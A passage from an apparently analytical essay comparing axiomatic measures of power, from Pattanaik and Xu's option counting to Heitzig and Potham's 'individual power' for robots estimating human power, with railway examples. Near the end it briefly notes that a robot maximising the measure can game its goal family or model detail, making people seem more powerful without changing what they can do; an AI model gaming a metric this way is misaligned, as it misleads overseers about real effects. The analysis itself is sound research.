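The natural way to argue that power has one right measure is to list what any acceptable measure must do and then prove that only one formula does it. Two theorems best support this view. Welfare economists published the first, about menus of options, in 1990, and AI safety researchers published the second, about the chances of attaining goals, in August 2026. Their axioms differ a good deal, but when nothing depends on chance, both lead to measuring power by counting.

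### Counting options

Economists usually value a menu by the best thing on it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked instead how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms for menus drawn from a finite list of options:

- Any two menus with a single option rank equally.
- A menu of two options ranks above a menu with only one of the two.
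- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, leaves their order unchanged.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, but not that it covers every pair of menus. Only one ranking satisfies the axioms, and it covers every pair anyway. It ranks one menu at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as many options. The railway yard example shows why.

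1. Menus of the same size tie. The menu {track 1} ties with {track 3}, so after one adds track 2 to both, {track 1, track 2} ties with {track 2, track 3}. In the same way {track 2} ties with {track 4}, and adding track 3 to both makes {track 2, track 3} tie with {track 3, track 4}. So {track 1, track 2} ties with {track 3, track 4}. Exchanging one option at a time like this turns any menu into any other of its size.
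2. One more option always ranks higher. The menu {track 1, track 2} ranks above {track 1}. Adding track 3 to both puts {track 1, track 2, track 3} above {track 1, track 3}, and one can go on adding options until the smaller menu is whichever one is of interest.
3. Larger menus beat smaller ones. Take a menu of five options and another of three, and remove any two options from the first. What remains ranks below the original five, by step 2, and ties with the other menu, by step 1.

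Full neutrality and strict monotonicity would together imply the same result directly. Pattanaik and Xu assume much less of each, since their first two axioms concern only menus with one or two options. Someone who doubts that all ten-option menus are equal may still accept that all one-option menus are, because they offer no choice. The third axiom then extends these comparisons to larger menus.

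Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a similar proof and then weakens the axioms to find out which matters most. If the axioms require only that adding a second option never lowers a menu's rank, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If the third axiom is also weakened, so that adding the same option to two menus may turn a difference into a tie but may not reverse it, one can also count options up to a cap and ignore the rest. Under a cap of three, for example, a fourth track adds nothing. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that the key axiom is the one that ranks all single options equally.

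In their summary, Pattanaik and Xu call the axioms "plausible" and the counting rule "naive". A sceptic who rejects the rule might therefore ask which axiom is less plausible than it looked. If tracks 1 and 2 run side by side to the same depot while track 3 leads to the harbour, the menus {track 1} and {track 3} tie, and they still tie when track 2 is added to both. A choice between two routes to the depot then ranks equal to a choice between the depot and the harbour. Several later rankings try to improve on this. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes one that Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000, which sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups, but it requires someone to decide which options are similar.

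Foster defends counting options by arguing that the complaint that a count ignores their quality has little force when nobody has any information about that quality. This defence suits a measure of power for an agent whose goals are unknown. Where the agent's preferences are known, Foster thinks it would be hard to justify ignoring them, and replaces the first axiom with one that ranks single options as the agent does. Foster also adds an axiom that if a menu ranks at least as high as each of two others, it ranks at least as high as the two combined. Together with the weaker forms of the other axioms, these lead to another unique ranking, which orders menus by their best option, or in the terms used above, by attainable utility for a single goal.

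Uniqueness alone is weak support for a measure, because different axioms single out a different measure just as firmly. The choice between the two depends on whether one knows what the agent wants. There is, however, a second argument for the count. Foster describes a proposal by Kenneth Arrow to assign probabilities to an agent's possible preferences and average the value of the best option over them. When every preference ordering is equally likely, this can also reduce to a count. POWER with uniform rewards, which equals k/(k + 1) for k sure outcomes, is the same kind of average and gives the same ranking as the count.

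### The chance of attaining one goal

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does not cover options that may fail, such as pulling a lever that slips. Foster, however, reads it as a theorem about adding up a contribution from each option, which suggests an extension where an option can belong to a menu to any degree between 0 and 1. Foster conjectures that similar axioms would then lead to a sum Σ f(v), where v is an option's degree of membership and f is some increasing function. Heitzig and Potham arrive at a sum of this form, with the capability to attain a goal in place of the degree of membership, and their axioms restrict f much further.

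Their derivation has two stages. The first assigns a capability C(g) to a single goal g, which they represent as the set of states in which the goal counts as attained. In their setting, a robot estimates the power of people around it, using a model of how each person would behave in pursuit of each goal. They ask for six things:

- Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is when the person pursues the goal.
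- It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
- It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, and less than 1 otherwise.
- Before the goal is attained, it depends only on how likely the various capabilities are at the next step.
- This dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- If two situations lead to the same next state with the same probability, that shared possibility does not affect which of them ranks higher.

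The last condition is the independence axiom from the theory of choice under risk, and it does the same work here as there. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that one can rank the possible distributions of next-step capabilities by the average of some function f of them. Before the goal is attained, then,

C(now) = F( average of f(C(next)) )

where f and F are continuous and increasing, F(f(0)) = 0 and F(f(1)) is below 1.

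The axioms do not constrain f and F any further. Heitzig and Potham considered stricter axioms about mixing probabilities, but thought them hard to defend unless one already accepts rational choice theory. They call it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" and use the simplest functions available. They set f(x) = x and have F multiply by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Capability then equals the average of γ^t, where t is the number of steps to the goal and failure counts as zero. With γ = 0.9, an 80 percent chance of reaching a goal in two steps gives a capability of 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65.

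### From many goals to one number

In the second stage, Heitzig and Potham combine the capabilities for all the candidate goals. The table lists their seven axioms and the form the measure must take once each is added.

| Axiom | Requirement | Form so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutrality | Only the spread of capabilities matters, not which goal has which | |
| 2. Strict increase | Power varies continuously and rises with each capability | |
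| 3. Independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect their order | |
| 4. Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with zero capability changes nothing | F(Σ f(C)) |
| 5. Reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f strictly convex |
| 6. Common delay | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor does not affect the order | f(C) = C^ζ with ζ > 1 |
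| 7. Additivity | The power in two independent games together is the sum of the power in each | log₂ Σ C^ζ |

The functions f and F in this table are not the ones in the formula for a single goal. Axiom 3 leads to the sum because it allows anyone comparing two situations to ignore the goals on which the situations agree. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu implies that each goal then makes a separate contribution to a total. Neutrality makes this contribution the same function f for every goal, and axiom 4 makes it zero for an unreachable goal. Debreu's theorem needs at least three goals, but axiom 4 extends the result to smaller cases, since one can always add an unreachable third goal.

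Axiom 5 concerns the shape of f. Suppose a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8. The axiom counts this as a gain, so the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 must add more than the fall from 0.4 to 0.2 takes away. If this holds at every level and for shifts of every size, f curves upwards.

Many functions curve upwards, but most of them violate the next axiom. Take f(C) = (C + C²)/2. One goal attained for sure scores 1, which is more than the 0.96 total for two goals at 0.6 each. Now let a delay halve every capability. The single goal scores 0.375 and the two goals score 0.39 in total, so the same delay to both situations has reversed their order. To prevent this, f(γC) must be the same multiple of f(C) for every C, and only powers of C meet this condition. For the function to curve upwards, the exponent must also be above 1.

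Axiom 7 leads to the logarithm. Suppose an operator works two unconnected yards at once, with two sure tracks in one and three in the other. There are 2 × 3 = 6 joint goals, such as "track 1 here and track 3 there". In general, the sum over joint goals is the product of the two separate sums, so F has to turn products into sums, as in Shannon's proof. The operator has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, with 1 bit from the first yard and 1.58 from the second. Using the logarithm affects only the scale, because any increasing F ranks situations in the same way. Anyone who cares only about the ranking can therefore stop at axiom 6.

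If time and chance play no role, every capability is 1 or 0. With k attainable goals, the sum is k for any ζ, and individual power is log₂ k. Neutrality, strict increase and the axiom on unreachable goals are enough to get the ranking. The strongest argument that one measure is right is that two groups with different aims, working 36 years apart, arrived at the same ranking. But Heitzig and Potham count goals while Pattanaik and Xu count options, and the two counts agree only if each sure outcome is one goal.

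### Two gaps in the derivation

The proof of the last step assumes that a person's capability for a joint goal is the product of the capabilities for its parts. Probabilities of independent events multiply this way, but Heitzig and Potham also discount capability by the time a goal takes, and two games played at once take only as long as the slower one. Suppose a person is certain to attain each of two goals in one time step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The capability for each goal is then 0.9. The person attains both goals after the same time step, so the capability for the joint goal is also 0.9, but the proof requires it to be 0.81.

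Mending the proof would not let us keep all the axioms, because they conflict. The conflict appears in a game that moves from a start state to an end state whatever anyone does, where the goals are "be at the start" and "be at the end".

1. At the start, the capabilities are 1 and γ.
2. Play two copies of the game at once. The joint goal "both at the start" has capability 1, and "both at the end" has capability γ. The two mixed goals have capability zero, because the copies move together, so axiom 4 allows us to ignore them.
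3. The pair of games therefore has the same power as one game. By additivity it also has twice as much, so power at the start is zero.
4. When the game is over, the capabilities are 0 and 1, both for one copy and, apart from unreachable goals, for two. By the same reasoning, power at the end is zero as well.
5. But capabilities of 1 and γ must give more power than 1 and 0, by axiom 2, which is a contradiction.

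Axioms 2, 4 and 7 cannot all hold alongside the six conditions on a single goal. The argument does not depend on the simple formula for capability, so choosing another f and F for single goals would not remove the conflict.

The other gap concerns reliability. Axiom 5 is about capabilities, and the six conditions on a single goal do not determine how capability relates to probability. Instead of averaging the next-step capabilities, one could average their squares, take the square root and multiply by γ, and all six conditions would still hold. A chance of one half at the next step would then give a capability of 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ. With ζ = 2, squaring undoes the square root, and a choice between two coin tosses ties with a choice between two sure outcomes. With ζ = 1.5, the choice between coin tosses scores higher. But Heitzig and Potham use this pair to illustrate axiom 5, and they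 want the choice between sure outcomes to score higher. It does so in their measure because of the pragmatic choice of f and F.

A defender can close both gaps by restricting the theorem to goals about how a game finally ends, ignoring how long that takes, and applying the axioms directly to the probabilities of attaining those goals. Joint probabilities then multiply as the proof requires, and axiom 5 rewards reliability in the ordinary sense. Axiom 6 also becomes unnecessary. If the second of two independent games has a single candidate goal, attained with probability y, then playing it alongside the first multiplies every probability by y. By additivity, this changes the power in every situation by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

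The theorem still holds for a narrower range of cases, where log₂ Σ p^ζ with ζ above 1 is the only possible form. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow this version because they permit a discount factor of exactly 1, but they keep Heitzig and Potham's recursion and call it the "simplest admissible choice".

### What someone still has to choose

The most important free choice is ζ, because it can change the ranking. Suppose one yard has four levers, each of which sends the wagon to its own track with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one of the other three at random, while another yard offers a sure choice between two tracks. With ζ = 2, the four levers give 1.36 bits and the sure choice gives 1 bit. With ζ = 4, the levers give only 0.71 bits and the sure choice still gives 1. The order changes at about ζ = 3.1, and the axioms allow values on either side.

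Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for three reasons, the main one being symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each of them a goal. If the person can pick any of them for sure, individual power is 2 bits. If one outcome happens whatever the person does, individual power is zero, and one might say that neither the person nor nature has any power. If the outcome is random, with probability 1/4 each whatever the person does, individual power is 2(1 − ζ) bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature being all-powerful, the mirror image of the first, so they want it to score −2 bits, which requires ζ = 2.

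This argument is hard to combine with coverage, the proposed requirement that every state belong to at least one goal. Under coverage, the person's current state always satisfies some goal, and that goal has a capability of 1, so the sum is at least 1 and power can never be negative. If we add a goal for the starting state to the example and ignore discounting, the first two cases score 2.32 bits and 1 bit. Symmetry would then require the random draw to score −0.32 bits, which no ζ can produce.

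The second reason relates individual power to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person who makes one choice, with single outcomes as goals, individual power is never less than the maximum over the person's possible behaviours of

(information about the action in the outcome) − (ζ − 1) × (uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known)

For ζ = 1, this is empowerment. For ζ = 2, the second term is subtracted once, which they find particularly simple. With the two coin tosses, the outcome gives 1 bit of information about the action and leaves 1 bit uncertain, so the difference is zero, as is individual power. With the slipping lever, the difference is 0.06 bits and individual power is 0.70, so the two quantities can differ widely. The third reason is a resemblance to Rényi's entropy with α = 2.

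These are considerations of elegance, and they give little reason to reject ζ = 3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the exponent a meaning by treating C^ζ as the probability of an abstract success when the person pursues a given goal. For ζ = 2 and no discounting, this is the probability of attaining the goal twice in two independent attempts. This reading doesn't favor ζ = 2, since a measure of power could be based on three successes in a row as reasonably as on two.

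The discount factor γ and the list of goals are also free. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a careless or manipulative choice of list would distort the result, since some goals may appear in many more variations than others or be much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises individual power can game the choice of its goal family. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making each individual state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But whoever decides what counts as a state then chooses the goals, and can add one by dividing a state in two.

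Finally, the additivity axiom requires coverage, an assumption about the list that ensures at least one capability is always positive. Without it, a person might be unable to attain any goal. If that person also played a second, independent game, every joint goal would still be out of reach, so their power would be unchanged, and additivity would imply that the second game added nothing. Since this holds for any second game, no game could confer any power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage and let individual power fall to minus infinity when every goal is out of reach. This also works, because adding a finite number to minus infinity leaves it unchanged.

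### Measured against Shannon's theorem

Even after repair, the theorem about individual power leaves open an exponent that affects the ranking, so it resembles Rényi's result more than Shannon's. Shannon's grouping rule fixes the exponent for entropy, which raises the question of what a grouping rule would do for power.

Let Σ p^ζ be the effective number of goals, and suppose an operator must first get the wagon to a junction that leads to various final tracks. The operator must succeed at both stages to attain a final goal, so the probabilities multiply. The effective number at the start is therefore the sum of the effective numbers at the junctions, each weighted by p^ζ, where p is the probability of getting to that junction when the operator tries. So there is a grouping rule for every ζ, with weights that depend on ζ. Shannon weighted the later choice by the probability itself that it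 arises. Using the same weighting here would fix the exponent at ζ = 1, which the reliability axiom rules out.

Shannon also put more trust in what his formula could do than in the axioms, and results showing what individual power can do have begun to appear. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an observer who tries to infer from what happens which goal a person was pursuing. For goals that exclude one another and are equally likely beforehand, they prove that the observer gains a guaranteed minimum of information, which increases with individual power. If a person can attain each of two goals with probability 0.9, the guarantee is 0.53 bits for ζ = 1. The theorem holds for every ζ of 1 or more, so it does not select an exponent. If anything, it also favours ζ = 1, where the guarantee is strongest. For ζ = 2, the same person's individual power guarantees only about 0.30 bits.

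Another limit is that Heitzig and Potham assume, before any of the seven axioms, that power depends only on the person's capabilities for the goals on the list. Shannon similarly assumed that uncertainty depends only on probabilities, but few people had a rival idea of what else it might depend on, whereas for power there are rival ideas. For example, an operator might have three levers, each of which sends the wagon to track 1 half the time. The other half of the time, the first lever sends it to track 2, the second to track 3 and the third to track 4. The operator's best chance of reaching each track is one half, as with the two coin tosses.

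| Measure | Two coin tosses | Three levers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual power, ζ = 2, single tracks as goals | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.79 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Individual power is the same in both yards for every ζ, empowerment ranks the coin tosses higher, and POWER ranks the three levers higher. The axioms do not show that the last two rankings are mistaken, because the axioms apply only to measures that depend on capabilities alone, and empowerment and POWER both use more of the table. An advocate of POWER could point out that the three-lever operator can hold on to a good track 1 and still choose among the others, which a list of best chances for single tracks leaves out.

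The formula also came before the axioms. Heitzig and Potham already used the same formula for combining goals in their 2025 paper, but they chose most of it rather than deriving it. They described the logarithm as "somewhat arbitrary" and set ζ above 1 to give a robot an incentive to reduce uncertainty. The axioms that lead to these features appeared a year later. That does not make the axioms false, and mathematicians often find axioms for a formula already in use. But the agreement between formula and axioms is weaker evidence than it would be if the axioms had led to an unexpected formula. Wanting to influence a robot's behaviour is also a different reason for adopting an axiom than believing it describes what power is.

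Heitzig and Potham would probably accept much of this. They call their approach "partially axiomatic" and try to capture only those aspects of existing notions of power that a robot can reliably infer from its model of the world. They describe ζ and the discount factor as normative parameters, which people should set according to the behaviour they want. They also advise against having a robot maximise the measure without restraint, partly because it will almost certainly miss some subtle but important aspects of power. The axioms are useful to a designer because these few broad principles reduce the choice of a formula to an exponent, a discount factor and a list of goals. Someone who thinks that power has one right measure still needs an argument, beyond the axioms, for a particular choice of all three.

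## Neutrality between goals against redescription of outcomes

Of these three choices, the list of goals causes the most trouble, because it is where neutrality conflicts with the strong form of redescription invariance. If a measure treats every goal on the list alike and does not depend on which list one uses, it gives every agent the same power in situations without chance.

### The proof

Suppose one railway operator can send a wagon to track 1 (outcome a) or track 2 (outcome b), while another can only send it to track 3 (outcome c). Their menus are {a, b} and {c}. The second operator has always been able to leave the wagon's doors open or shut, but the list of outcomes ignores doors. We now split c into c₁, with the doors open, and c₂, with the doors shut.

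1. By invariance, the second operator has as much power with {c₁, c₂} on the new list as with {c} on the old one. The first operator's menu and power stay as they were.
2. On the new list both menus contain two outcomes. Exchanging a with c₁ and b with c₂ turns one menu into the other, so by neutrality they confer equal power.
3. The menus {a, b} and {c} therefore conferred equal power all along, and two options are worth no more than one.

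We can compare a menu of ten outcomes with a menu of one by splitting the one outcome into ten. This works for menus of any two sizes, provided the larger menu leaves out something on the list. The only distinction that might remain is between agents who can bring about everything on the list and agents who cannot. That distinction also disappears if someone adds outcomes that never occur, such as green wagons where every wagon is brown. Nobody can then bring about everything on the list, yet even the weak form of invariance forbids the addition from changing anyone's power.

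A defender could object that the proof splits only one outcome. If every outcome splits into the same number of versions, counting ranks the menus as before, because the number of outcomes in each menu is multiplied by the same amount. The share of the list that an agent controls also stays the same. The menu {a, b} contains two of the three outcomes, and after each outcome is split in two, it contains four of the six. So neutrality is compatible with invariance under even splits. But many details divide outcomes unevenly. Doors, for instance, split the outcomes that involve closed wagons but not those that involve flat ones.

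### Copies of an option

Strict monotonicity conflicts with the strong form of invariance even without neutrality. Suppose a town that has only red buses buys a blue one. If the list records colour, a passenger's menu grows from {red bus} to {red bus, blue bus}, and power must rise. If the list omits colour, the menu is {bus} before and after, and power must stay the same. Weak monotonicity avoids this conflict because it allows the two menus to tie.

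Measures that count outcomes treat the copy as a full option. Recording colour raises empowerment from 0 bits to 1, and POWER with independent uniform rewards from 1/2 to 2/3. Splitting an outcome can also reverse a ranking. The menu {a, b} has a POWER of 2/3 and {c} has 1/2, but splitting c into three versions raises the POWER of {c} to 3/4. The independent draws that TurnTrout proposed restore neutrality, but they make the result depend on how finely the outcomes are divided.

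One could drop the independence assumption and suppose instead that the two buses have the same reward with probability q and independent rewards otherwise. The POWER of {red bus, blue bus} is then 2/3 − q/6, which is about 0.52 for q = 0.9, so the copy adds very little. But if a bus and a train still have independent rewards, a choice between them has a POWER of 2/3, and the measure is no longer neutral between goals. Choosing q means taking a view on how often colour matters.

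### Measuring the range of options

Welfare economists met the same problem in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem about counting options, which ranks two routes to one depot as high as a choice between two destinations. Van Hees (2004) recounts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that Pattanaik and Xu themselves suggested giving up the axiom that adding the same option to two menus leaves their order unchanged. For instance, a red car adds more to a menu with a train than to a menu with a blue car.

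In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) ranks menus by the range of their options rather than their number. Options are points in a space, and the range of a menu is its convex hull, the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains all its points. For two points, this is the line segment between them. Shifting a whole menu, or reflecting it along one dimension, leaves its rank unchanged. Adding an option raises the rank if the option lies outside the hull and makes no difference if it lies inside. These axioms imply that one menu ranks at least as high as another if shifting and reflecting the second can make its hull fit inside the hull of the first.

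The ranking leaves many pairs of menus uncompared. For example, if one menu spans three units in one direction and one in the other, and a second menu spans two units each way, neither fits inside the other. Klemisch-Ahlert does not allow rotations either, because some dimensions may matter more than others.

The ranking also gives no credit for options in the middle. If opinions lie on a scale from left to right, permission to express only the two extremes gives as much freedom as permission to express everything. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extremes are permitted. Van Hees finds it odd, and adds that a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions would then offer less free speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

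Range solves the problem of copies only if someone has already decided which options are copies. If colour is a dimension of the space, the red and blue buses are two ends of a segment, and the pair ranks above the red bus alone. Otherwise, they are the same point. Klemisch-Ahlert considers four kinds of space, from bundles of goods to Amartya Sen's "functionings", the things a person is able to do or be. She acknowledges that it is hard to put something like self-respect on a numerical scale.

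One can also combine range with counting. Klemisch-Ahlert gives axioms for counting first and using range to break ties, for doing the reverse, and for ranking two menus only when both criteria agree. Counting first brings the problem of copies back in full, while using range first limits it to menus that tie on range, where a copy still counts.

### Grouping similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, instead count groups of similar options, assuming that any two options are either similar or not. They divide a menu into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and rank menus by the smallest number of groups needed. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, shows that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. The first ranks all single-option menus equally, and the other two are versions of monotonicity and composition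 that refer to similarity. If the two buses are similar to each other but not to the train, the buses form one group, and a menu with a bus and the train has two.

Nehring and Puppe observe in *Diversity* that similarity rarely divides options neatly, because one option can be similar to two others that are not similar to each other. Suppose three tracks end at 0, 6 and 12 kilometres along a line, and destinations within 7 kilometres of each other count as similar. The middle destination can be grouped with either neighbour, so two groups are enough. With a limit of 5 kilometres there are three groups, and with a limit of 12 there is one. A small change in the limit can therefore change the measure of power abruptly. Van Hees objects that the rule also ignores degrees of difference. If no two options are similar, a choice between a blue train and a red bus counts the same as a choice between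 a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Degrees of difference can enter without a numerical distance. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, assume only that one can rank pairs of options by how dissimilar they are. They use three axioms:

- Menus of two options rank as their pairs do.
- Adding options never lowers a menu's rank.
- A menu that is at least as diverse as any two of three groups of options taken together is at least as diverse as all three together.

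Only one transitive ranking satisfies these axioms, and it compares menus by their most dissimilar pair alone.

In Bervoets and Gravel's example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair of transport options, followed by driving and walking. A choice between walking and taking the train therefore ranks equally with a choice among walking, taking the train, driving and cycling. A choice between driving and walking ranks above a choice among driving, cycling and taking the train. They call this the "veto power" of the two most dissimilar options. A variant that breaks ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair avoids the first result but not the second.

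Copies can still improve a menu here. Bervoets and Gravel assume that two distinct options are always more dissimilar than an option and itself, so a blue bus improves a menu that contains only a red one, and in the variant it improves every menu. Anyone who wants the blue bus to add nothing has to leave it off the list or call it the same option as the red one.

### Options that someone could want

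Another remedy is to count only options whose removal from a menu would reduce freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call these options essential to the menu. To compare two menus, they combine them, identify the options essential to the combined menu, and count how many of those each original menu contains. If every option is always essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each menu. Alternatively, one can start from a set of preferences that a reasonable person might have, and treat an option as essential to a menu if at least one of these preferences ranks it best there.

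This remedy deals well with options that nobody would choose, such as being beheaded at dawn (an example from Bervoets and Gravel), but not with copies. Suppose reasonable people differ only over whether a bus is better than a train, and nobody cares about colour. In a menu with both buses and the train, each option is among the best for someone, so all three are essential. A choice between the two buses still ties with a choice between the red bus and the train, which is the result the remedy was meant to avoid.

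Puppe and Xu mention that one can exclude indifference between options. If everyone then puts the red bus just ahead of the blue bus, the blue bus is no longer essential, and a choice between the buses ranks lower, as it should. But a choice between the blue bus and the train also ranks below a choice between the red bus and the train, though only the colour of the bus differs and it hardly matters. Puppe and Xu say that their ranking leaves out similarity, and trace this to their axiom that inessential options should not affect a comparison.

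The ranking can also be circular. Suppose nobody would take any of three bus lines if a car were available, while some people would cycle and some would walk whatever the other options were.

1. The three bus lines rank above cycling and walking, by three essential options to two.
2. Cycling and walking rank above the car, by two to one.
3. The car ranks above the three bus lines, by one to none.

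Puppe and Xu prove that their ranking is transitive only if a single ordering of the options, with ties allowed, determines which are essential. To compare two menus, one then finds the best options across both and counts how many of these each menu contains.

Bervoets and Gravel combine the two remedies by looking only at the options that some reasonable preference would choose and comparing menus by the most dissimilar pair among those. This violates weak monotonicity, because adding an option can lower a menu's score. Suppose a menu contains walking and the train, and some reasonable preferences favor each. If we add a car that all reasonable preferences rank above both, only the car would be chosen, so the menu's score drops to that of a single option. Bervoets and Gravel regard this as a limit on the method's usefulness.

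### The trouble with distances

Van Hees tries to keep the structure of Pattanaik and Xu's original axioms, using numerical distances between options to change only the axiom about adding an option. Under the revised axiom, if two menus tie and the same option is added to both, the menu from which that option is more distant should rank higher. If one menu already ranks higher, and the new option is at least as distant from it as from the other, that menu should still rank higher. This axiom requires a definition of the distance between an option and a whole menu. The obvious definition is the distance to the nearest option on the menu.

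Four points on a line, numbered 1 to 4 and spaced one kilometre apart, are enough to produce a contradiction if we again assume that single options tie.

1. Start with {1} and {4}, and add 3 to both. It is two kilometres from 1 and one from 4, so {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}. Now add 2, which is one kilometre from the nearest point of each menu. So {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}.
2. Start again with {1} and {4}, but add 2 first and then 3. By the same reasoning in mirror image, {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 3}.

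The argument holds even if the ranking is not transitive. It shows that an option's contribution depends on which options were already present, so the order of adding options affects the result. Nehring and Puppe describe the same difficulty in a measure of biodiversity that the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992. In that measure, each new species adds its distance from the nearest one already present. For points at 0, 1 and 2, adding them from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the middle one last gives 2 + 1 = 3. The total is independent of the order only if, among any three points, the two largest distances are equal. Distances in an evolutionary tree can have this property, unlike distances between points on a line.

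Van Hees then tries other definitions of distance to a menu. Using the distance to the farthest option leads to a contradiction with four points, and using a weighted average of the nearest and farthest distances leads to a contradiction with five, under a somewhat stronger axiom. All these definitions ignore some of the options on the menu, so he next tries the sum of the distances to all of them. This gives a consistent ranking, by the total distance between all pairs of options, but it can favor near copies over more distinct options. If a menu has points at 0 and 10, adding an option at 5 increases the total by 5 + 5 = 10, while adding a near copy of the first option, at −0.1, increases it by 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2.

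To prevent this, van Hees adds an axiom that a near copy never contributes more than an option far from everything on the menu. The example shows that this axiom conflicts with the sum of distances whenever more distant options must contribute more. The same conflict arises with the average distance and, on a long enough line of points, with a weighted combination of the sum and the nearest distance.

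These results concern particular definitions of distance and particular axioms, so they do not prove that freedom and diversity are incompatible. Van Hees mentions two approaches that avoid the contradictions. One uses a weaker axiom about adding options. The other, by Nehring and Puppe, does not start from distances at all. It gives a weight of zero or more to each attribute that options can have, and values a menu by the total weight of the attributes that appear in it at least once:

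value of a menu = Σ (weight of each attribute that some option on the menu has)

For example, suppose being a bus has weight 1, being a train has weight 1, and each of the colours red, blue and grey has weight 0.1. The red bus alone scores 1.1, and adding the blue bus raises the total to 1.2. The red bus and a grey train together score 2.2. Adding an option never lowers the total, and the rankings never form a circle. If the colours have weight zero, adding the blue bus doesn't change the total, as invariance requires. Of the repairs considered here, this one comes closest to working, but someone has to choose the weights, and with n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each non-empty set of options.

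### Could the world supply the classes?

Each repair adds something to the bare list of outcomes, such as a space, a similarity relation, a set of reasonable preferences or a set of weights. The proof shows that some addition is unavoidable. A measure that is unaffected by splitting c into c₁ and c₂, but still ranks {a, b} above {c}, must also rank {a, b} above {c₁, c₂}, so it needs information that distinguishes the two pairs. That information may not have to be a judgement about which differences matter.

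Physics might provide a measure of how different two outcomes are, such as their distance apart in space or the energy it takes to turn one into the other. A robot's sensors could also settle which outcomes count as different, as they do in many calculations of empowerment. No goals would enter such a measure, so it would satisfy the strong form of goal independence as stated, but it would not treat goals alike. For example, two keys may differ by half a millimetre when only one of them opens the door, and a measure based on physical distance would give little weight to the goal of having the right key. A measure based on sensors avoids this mistake only if the sensors can detect the difference, and fitting a better camera would increase measured power without enabling the robot to do anything new.

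A causal account looks more promising, because it would separate the keys by what happens when someone uses them. Two outcomes could count as the same if every later event is equally likely after either. Applied strictly, this test separates almost all outcomes in a detailed model, since a blue bus reflects light differently from a red one and passengers remember it differently. In a model that stops at the final outcomes, it separates none of them, because there are no later events. A useful version has to specify which later events count or how large a difference can be ignored. That is again a judgement about what matters, though perhaps one that people with different goals could share.

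One can also deny that copies are a problem. A passenger who can now take a blue bus can do something that was impossible before, whether or not anyone cares. Van Hees notes that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of options affects freedom, and Carter (2004) argues that separating freedom from freedom of choice may help to settle the dispute about similarity. Such a view keeps neutrality but gives up invariance. The count must then start from a privileged description, and if that is the finest one available, most of the count will come from trivial variations, such as exactly where the wagon stops.

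### Goals taken from the state space

Since Heitzig and Potham's goals are sets of states, their list can include "the wagon is on track 3" without any goal about doors. Splitting c then leaves individual power unchanged, because the operator attains the same goal as before. Neutrality also holds, but only between the goals on the list. Without chance or delay, the sum inside their logarithm is Nehring and Puppe's measure, with weight 1 for goals on the list and weight 0 for all other sets. This is because an attribute and a goal are both sets of outcomes, and an agent can attain a goal exactly when its menu contains an outcome with the matching attribute.

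Listing every set of outcomes does not avoid the choice. With outcomes a, b and c there are eight sets, counting the empty one. An agent with the menu {a, b} can attain six of them, and an agent with {c} can attain four. Splitting c into two outcomes gives sixteen sets, of which each agent can attain twelve, so they tie, as the proof shows they must.

The proposal to make each single state a goal has the same weakness, and it also makes the result depend on how finely the model divides time. Heitzig and Potham derive a convenient formula for it when the possible futures form a branching tree:

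2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

Here I(s) is individual power in state s, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the person's chance of reaching s′ if they try. Suppose a person moves from one state to a final state without any choice. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the sum over goals is 1 + 0.81, and individual power is 0.86 bits. If the model also records a halfway state and adjusts the discount factor to the shorter steps, the sum becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, and individual power rises to 1.44 bits. A person who can choose between two final states, in a model without halfway states, has 1.39 bits. So a person with no choice can rank above a person with a choice just because the model describes the journey in more detail.

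The designer therefore has to choose a state space instead of choosing goals. That might still be the better choice to have to make, because the model's states must also support accurate predictions, which somewhat limits how the designer can define them. Heitzig and Potham also hope to obtain goals from the internal representations of states and goals in large language models. The categories would then reflect the distinctions that people talk about. They would depend on everyone whose writing went into the training data rather than on a single designer's judgement, but the list might still omit goals that few people mention.

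Accuracy does not determine how detailed a model should be, since two models can both predict well even if only one includes doors. If a robot tries to increase human power, using the more detailed model could make people appear more powerful without changing what they can do. Heitzig and Potham list the choices of level of detail and of goals among the points where a system could slip into "wishful thinking", and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

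## Reliability against monotonicity and redescription

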